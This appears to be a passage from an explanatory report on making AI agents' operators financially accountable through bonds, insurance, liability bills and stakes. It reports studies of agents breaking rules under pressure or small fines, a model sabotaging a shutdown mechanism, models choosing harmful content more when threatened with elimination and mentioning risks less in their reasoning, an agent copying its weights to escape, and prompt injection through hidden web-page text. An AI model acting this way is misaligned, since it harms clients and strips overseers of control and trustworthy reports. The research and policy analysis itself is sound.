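The study partly answers Shavell's worry about useful but poor parties. Other companies took over most of the excluded small companies' production. If the small companies had been uniquely good at running their wells, much of that production would have been lost. But the study can't show how many of the owners who left would have cleaned up their wells without a bond.

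### Bonds smaller than the clean-up bill

Many bonds in the industry are far too small to pay for a clean-up. In testimony on a Texas bill, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said that plugging a well cost an average of $23,000, while the bond for a single well was $2 per foot of depth, or $2,000 for a 1,000-foot well. A company could also buy one bond for all its wells, and some of these bonds covered more than 100 wells for $250,000.

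A single $250,000 bond covering all of an operator's wells resembles one stake behind many copies of an agent. The bond provides $2,500 per well for 100 wells, but only $500 per well for 500. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes Weatherly Oil and Gas, which went bankrupt in 2019 and left behind several hundred wells in Texas.

Bonds on federal land were similarly low. The campaign group Public Citizen estimated that they totaled $190 million, based on an average of $2,122 a well for about 89,350 wells. Even at a low estimate of $35,000 a well, cleaning up the wells would cost $3.1 billion, so the bonds would cover about 6%. The group's *Fueling Failure* examined large drilling companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020. These companies held $281 million in bonds and estimated their environmental costs at $1.6 billion.

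A company that owes $35,000 for a clean-up and has posted a $2,122 bond saves nearly $33,000 by walking away, if nobody can collect the rest. When 2021 ended, federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 known orphan wells, according to a count cited in *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026).

Yet many companies plug their wells even when the bond is small. The Railroad Commission of Texas reports that the industry plugged 7,375 wells without state money in the year to August 2020. Companies that intend to keep drilling have licences and other assets to protect, so low bonds matter most for companies that are about to close.

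Owners can also move wells to such companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Low-earning wells were especially likely to go to companies that were worth little. These wells went on producing about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) argues in *Unreclaimed Oil and Gas Wells in New Mexico Hurt American Taxpayers* that low bonds encourage these transfers.

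The obvious remedy is a larger bond, but small producers object that it ties up money they need for clean-up. A federal rule introduced under President Biden called for the minimum bond to rise from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease, and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025), one small operator said that tying up its cash would leave less for plugging old wells. The objection is strongest for a company that would have done the clean-up anyway.

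### How far oil wells resemble software

The Texas results suggest that compulsory bonds can reduce harm by changing who operates, even if the bonds don't cover the whole cost. Sureties had reason to charge careless companies more, and the riskiest companies left. A marketplace for AI agents might get the same benefit from requiring a bond, as long as the surety could tell careless operators from careful ones.

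Sureties could assess the risk of Texas wells more easily than they can assess the risk of AI agents. A well stays in one place, its operator needs a licence and the cost of plugging it is fairly predictable. A company's past violations are also a reasonable guide to its future conduct. An agent's record may be a much weaker guide, because its operator can change the model or instructions overnight. The harm an agent could do also depends on which accounts and systems clients let it use, and that can change with every job.

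Texas could also stop an unbonded company from producing, but an AI operator that can't get a bond could move to another marketplace or offer its agent directly from another country. A payment company or a large marketplace could refuse to deal with unbonded operators, but this would affect only operators that needed its services.

Transfers are more worrying for software than for oil wells. An oil company has to find a buyer for a failing well, but an operator can move its riskiest agents into a new company that it owns and keep the safe ones in a well-funded company. A bonding rule would have to keep applying to the agent under its new owner, or require a new bond before the transfer.

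### Why insurers fear a shared fault

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 database operators for $1 million each and charges each one $10,000 a year. It collects $100 million a year and expects about 100 claims, which would cost about $100 million. If the failures are independent, total claims would rarely exceed $130 million, so a modest reserve is enough.

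If all 10,000 operators use a model with the same hidden fault, there may instead be a 1% chance that they all claim in the same year. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $10 billion at once. That would bankrupt the insurer, leaving it as judgment-proof as the operators it covers.

Insurers can protect themselves by limiting cover or refusing it. The reinsurer Munich Re has reportedly offered AI cover of up to $50 million, while some other insurers have excluded AI from their policies. Even with a $50 million limit per customer, 200 customers using the same faulty model could claim $10 billion in total. To control this risk, an insurer has to know which model each customer uses and limit its total cover for each model. Excluding AI protects the insurer, but the operator's clients can then recover only what the operator owns.

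Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that panellists at a Congressional Internet Caucus event on October 13 discussed a way to insure against catastrophic AI accidents, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, an American law on nuclear accidents. The Act requires operators of large reactors to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. It also limits their total liability.

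A common fund could pay for a failure that would bankrupt any one insurer, and it would give AI developers some reason to care about each other's safety. But the limit on liability recreates the judgment-proof problem for any harm above that limit. The fund also needs members that regulators can identify and that can afford to contribute. The largest AI developers would qualify, but many of the people who run agents wouldn't.

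### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American lawmakers have so far paid more attention to who is liable than to whether they can pay. On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

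- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

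The bill had not become law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed what would happen if it passed. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discuss, is a separate bill.)

The recklessness standard matters because prosecutors usually have to prove a defendant's state of mind. Speakers at the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill would let prosecutors rely instead on what the developer knew about the agent's abilities and what it did about them.

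The bill concerns hacking, so it would do little for the shop owner whose agent stole the $10,000 she had given it. It might not cover an agent that ruined a database it had permission to change, either. Clients would still have to rely on contract law or ordinary liability rules, such as negligence and product liability. Forkast describes a 2025 California law that prevents developers and users of AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

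The new civil liability would change very little for a company with $5,000, because none of the provisions that MeriTalk describes requires an operator to hold assets, insurance or a bond. The criminal provisions could matter more, because the threat of prison doesn't depend on what a company can pay. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison. Prison would be less of a threat to an operator who is anonymous or based abroad.

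Making developers liable would reach the companies with the most money, but their contracts may shift losses to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those customers are likely to have less money than the provider and less ability to correct the model. Injured third parties haven't agreed to those terms and may still be able to sue the provider.

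Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to financial responsibility, but only in how its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, presented it. He compared AI agents to cars, saying that American drivers need a licence plate and insurance and that AI agents have neither. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents on an organisation's network. The report mentions no duty to insure them.

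Compulsory car insurance is enforceable because the police can use a licence plate to trace an uninsured car to its owner. A law requiring AI operators to carry insurance would need a similar way to trace an agent to its operator. Otherwise the operators with the least to lose could ignore the law, and their victims would have no insurer to claim from and no operator to sue.

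## Whether losing a stake changes what an AI agent does

An operator with plenty to lose may still run an agent that commits breaches, because the agent makes many of the decisions itself. A stake can influence those decisions in two ways. The operator may select, instruct and supervise its agents more carefully to avoid losing money, or the agent itself may foresee the loss and refrain from the breach.

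### What each route requires

A stake works through the operator if the operator bears the loss and can prevent breaches for less than they would cost, as with the extra checks in earlier examples. The agent doesn't need to know about the stake. The operator might pay more for a model that commits fewer breaches.

Operators can choose between models that follow rules at different rates. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models to recommend a printer toner supplier for a simulated company. The models' instructions mentioned a state regulation on using suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination of model and conditions 25 times. Overall, the least compliant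 model chose a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted the results, so an operator would have to test the models itself.

Instructions and supervision also helped. When employees pressed the models to ignore the regulation, an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast, but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Asking a model to double-check a non-compliant choice often led it to switch to a compliant one. In 96% of violations, the regulation appeared in the model's stated reasoning, which would help an operator looking for breaches.

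In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals, MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations. An operator who had to pay those fines would have a strong reason to change models.

Putting an operator's money at stake can deter thefts that the operator plans and reduce breaches caused by a poor model, vague instructions or missing spending limits. It can't prevent breaches that a careful operator couldn't have foreseen or stopped at a reasonable cost. It is also weaker if other people share the loss. *AgentCity* calculates a stake of $376,259 for one kind of high-risk task and suggests that agents with little capital pool their money. If 100 operators contributed equally, the one whose agent committed the breach would lose only about $3,763.

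Deterring the agent itself could prevent some breaches that no human sees coming, because the agent knows what it is about to do. But the agent has to know about the stake and recognise when an action would put the stake at risk. Losing the stake must also set back the agent's goal more than the breach would advance it. Deterrence can't prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that believes a fake wholesaler is real doesn't see a breach to avoid.

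### The argument from resources

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs the agent route because operators can't know or watch everything their agents do. They compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Holding Wal-Mart liable may be useful, but the company often can't detect the danger in advance, while the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. Checking every decision an agent makes would remove much of the benefit of having one.

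Their case that an agent would respond to sanctions runs as follows:

1. An agent pursues goals and changes its approach when one option fails or becomes more costly.
2. Almost any goal requires resources. These include money, licences and permissions, and above all computing power, because an agent can't run without it.
3. Confiscating an agent's resources therefore makes its goal harder to achieve.
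4. A competent agent that learns of this risk will avoid conduct that leads to confiscation, unless the conduct would help its goal more than the confiscation would hurt it.

AI safety researchers usually see goal-seeking systems' tendency to acquire resources as a danger, and Arbel and colleagues point out that this need for resources also gives the law leverage. But the sanction has to reach the agent that made the decision. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

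One objection to this argument is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, and an AI agent may feel neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on feelings or consciousness, only on the agent recognising that it needs resources to achieve its goal and acting accordingly. They note that even bacteria change course to avoid toxins. They have also built an online simulation of how language models respond to changing legal incentives.

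The comparison with bacteria answers only part of the objection. A bacterium responds to a toxin it has already been exposed to, whereas an agent would have to respond to a future loss it knows only from a description. Experiments would have to establish whether language models do this reliably.

Another worry is that an agent will behave well only until it can gain more by defecting. The resource argument implies that some agents will do this. If only a $100,000 stake keeps an agent honest, the agent may complete hundreds of $10,000 orders and then steal the first $1 million that a client entrusts to it. Its clean record would not protect the client, so the amount entrusted to it would still need a limit.

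After such a defection, an agent might copy its weights, the numbers that make up its model, to a hidden location. Arbel and colleagues, who discuss this kind of escape, compare weights that nobody is running to "DNA in a test tube", because the copy would need computing power to do anything. Sellers would prefer to deal with a registered company that they could sue, but the copy could steal computing power or find a seller who asked no questions. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration and identity checks compulsory, partly because they expect some businesses to prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

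### Four cases where the argument fails

Suppose the operator starts a copy of the agent to handle the shop owner's order and deletes it once the order is complete. If the copy steals her money, the stake may be forfeited weeks after the copy is deleted. In that case, losing the stake doesn't make the copy's goal harder to achieve, unless that goal includes the success of other copies or the operator's future business.

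There is slight evidence that some models take account of their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that the computer held their only copy. However, resisting shutdown is very different from giving up a profitable theft to protect other copies' resources.

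For short-lived copies, Arbel and colleagues would rely on the AI that manages each of their proposed companies and outlasts the copies it starts. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* would hold an agent liable for violations by any agent to which it delegates work. Both arrangements resemble the operator route, except that an AI system does the operator's job.

An agent may also be able to achieve its whole goal with a single breach. Suppose its goal is to make a client's confidential document public. Publishing the document forfeits the stake, but the agent then has no further use for money or computing power, so no stake is large enough to deter it. The operator would instead have to deny it access to the document or require a person's approval before it published anything.

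An agent that doesn't know about the stake can't take it into account. Arbel and colleagues explicitly state the condition that the agent must learn of the risk. This condition can fail because the operator left the stake out of the instructions or because the agent lost track of it during a long task. Telling the agent about the stake is easy, but it can have unexpected effects.

An outsider might also manipulate the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a wholesaler's web page. If the agent is fooled into believing that the wholesaler has changed its bank account, it doesn't realise that paying the new account is a breach, so it isn't competent in the sense the argument requires. If the hidden text instead gives the agent a new goal, confiscating the operator's money may not hinder that goal, so the premise about confiscation fails. The operator can still protect itself by allowing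 payments only to approved accounts, which works even when the agent has been fooled.

### When a fine lowers compliance

In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, one version of the instructions stated neutrally that the state had enacted a regulation. When another version added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, six of the twelve models became less compliant. The fine equalled the saving from choosing the cheapest uncertified supplier, so with an audit unlikely, a violation was profitable on average.

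| Model | Compliance with no fine mentioned | Compliance with a small fine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% |

A direct command protected compliance better, but not in every model. When the instructions said that the regulation required certified suppliers, mentioning the small fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. Five models stayed at 100%. Smaller changes could be due to chance, because each result has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

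Okamoto and colleagues argue that the falls occurred because a stated fine turns a prohibition into a price. They compare them with a well-known study's finding that parents collected their children late from day care more often after the centres introduced a fine. The models may instead have assumed strict enforcement until their instructions told them that an audit was unlikely. On either explanation, telling an agent about a stake that is too small or rarely forfeited could be worse than giving it a plain rule.

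Stronger enforcement restored compliance in some models. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance under the direct command when the instructions described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200. In the neutral version with a small fine, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. A marketplace might therefore deter agents more effectively by publicising forfeitures than by announcing the size of its stakes.

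But pressure from the company often outweighed the fine. When the instructions included a board policy of minimising costs, five models complied at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. When an employee mentioned a deadline in the neutral version with a small fine, all twelve models complied at most 9% of the time. No other condition in the study affected every model so strongly. An operator who wants a breach can apparently get many agents to commit one, so threatening the agent with a loss can't replace a stake that the operator fears losing.

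The money in this experiment wasn't real, and the fine would have fallen on the company, so the experiment is a reasonable test of whether an agent considers its operator's losses. It isn't a reasonable test of the resource argument, because the models had instructions to save money and could respond to a fine without any concern for their own computing power.

### Threats to an agent's survival

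*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a threat to the agent itself. Ten models chose internet memes to post in simulated communities and earned points based on simulated votes. Some memes were harmful, such as those that used slurs or called for violence. In the high-pressure condition, the models were told they had to reach a target to stay in the market. Across 98 events, all ten chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%.

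Sakib and colleagues identify the elimination rule as the main cause, rather than the reward or any threatening language. This partly supports the resource argument, since the models changed their behaviour when their place in the market was at risk. But the threat made them behave worse, because elimination was the penalty for earning too little. An agent that must pay for its own computing power would be in a similar position, and a forfeiture that left it nearly out of money might make it more likely to commit another breach.

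However, self-preservation can't be the whole explanation. Three of the models chose harmful memes more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves, by an average of 9.1 points.

The simulation also removed 30% of harmful memes. Models kept choosing harmful memes at elevated rates in the rounds after a removal, and Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal didn't deter them. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the models most inclined to choose harmful memes would also have the most memes removed. The penalty may also have been too small to deter them, since the simulation often gave harmful memes the highest scores.

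Pressure also made the models harder to supervise. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, it mentioned a harm or risk every time without pressure, but only 43% of the time under pressure. An operator who relied on an agent's stated reasoning to detect breaches could miss more of them when the agent was most likely to commit them.

Evidence on whether more capable agents respond better to sanctions is mixed. The stronger models in *Business Arena* generally had fewer violations, but Sakib and colleagues found the largest increases in harmful choices among the more capable models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Agents in that experiment could choose each round to join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another.

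Letting agents punish each other can also reduce cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players of a public goods game could pay to penalise others after seeing their contributions. Cooperation fell when the game included this option, whether the instructions called the penalty a "fee", "deduction" or "punishment". Many penalties went to the wrong players, and penalising the wrong agent gives the guilty one no reason to change.

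Penalties have worked better on programs that learn from them directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of pricing programs that learned by trial and error. A penalty for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. These programs could incur the penalty many times and adjust. A language-model agent usually has to anticipate a forfeiture from a description, and if it stops running when its task ends, it never gets to learn from one.

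*BE-CTDE* (2026) has a design closer to a deposit. Its agents stake tokens, lose them if the system flags their behaviour, and are permanently excluded once their balance falls below a minimum. However, they are trained by reinforcement learning and are not language-model agents hired by strangers.

None of these experiments gave a language-model agent or its operator a real deposit to lose. A direct test would need to separate the two routes. Researchers could require a random half of operators to post real deposits, then tell a random half of those operators' agents about the deposits. If the deposits reduced breaches equally whether or not the agents knew about them, the operators' precautions would be the likely cause. A larger reduction among the agents that knew would be evidence that the agents themselves responded to the deposits.

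### Computing credits, permissions and future work

If an agent needs computing power more than money, a marketplace could take computing power as the stake. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* suggests compute bonds, which are deposits of processor time or credits for running a model.

For an operator with cash, a compute bond is much like a cash deposit. If an agent loses 1,000 hours of processor time at $2 an hour, the operator can replace those hours for $2,000. Credits that are about to expire would deter even less. The loss matters more to an agent that has a fixed allowance and no way to buy more, but the operator could start a copy with a new allowance.

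Permissions can be harder to replace. The proposal's first tier lets an agent do small, pre-approved tasks, and higher tiers let it start other agents and modify itself. To reach a higher tier, an agent has to pass tests of whether it follows constraints, rejects false information and behaves ethically under pressure. Its registration includes a hash of its weights, so changing the model invalidates the certification.

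A copy of a demoted agent could register under a new name and take the tests again. Since it has the same abilities as the original, it might well pass, so the operator would lose only the cost of testing. The marketplace could ban every agent with the same weights, but this would exclude other operators who use the same model. Operators could also easily evade the ban, because even a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash.

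Certification under this proposal also loses force over time, and agents face random retests. This helps detect agents that have become less reliable. But it also gives an agent less to lose, because forfeiting a permission that is about to lapse makes little difference.

The prospect of future work is a valuable stake only if clients are slow to trust a new name. An agent's stored memory may also be valuable, but its operator can back it up before a breach.

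| What the agent loses | How a copy could replace it | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing credits | The operator buys more | Market price |
| A permission that any new agent receives | Register a new name | Almost nothing |
| A permission that requires tests | Take the tests again | The cost of testing |
| A permission that belongs to a verified operator | It can't | Not replaceable by copying |
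| Future work | Win clients under a new name | Depends on how quickly clients trust it |
| Stored memory | Restore a backup | Almost nothing |

A permission that belongs to a verified operator is the hardest for a copy to replace, because withdrawing it affects every copy the operator could start. Deterrence then works mainly through the operator, and the marketplace has to know who the operator is. Withdrawal would also stop copies that had done nothing wrong, so a marketplace might first restrict the operator to low-value jobs and exclude it only after repeated breaches. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes similar escalation, with tighter limits or longer exclusions for later violations.
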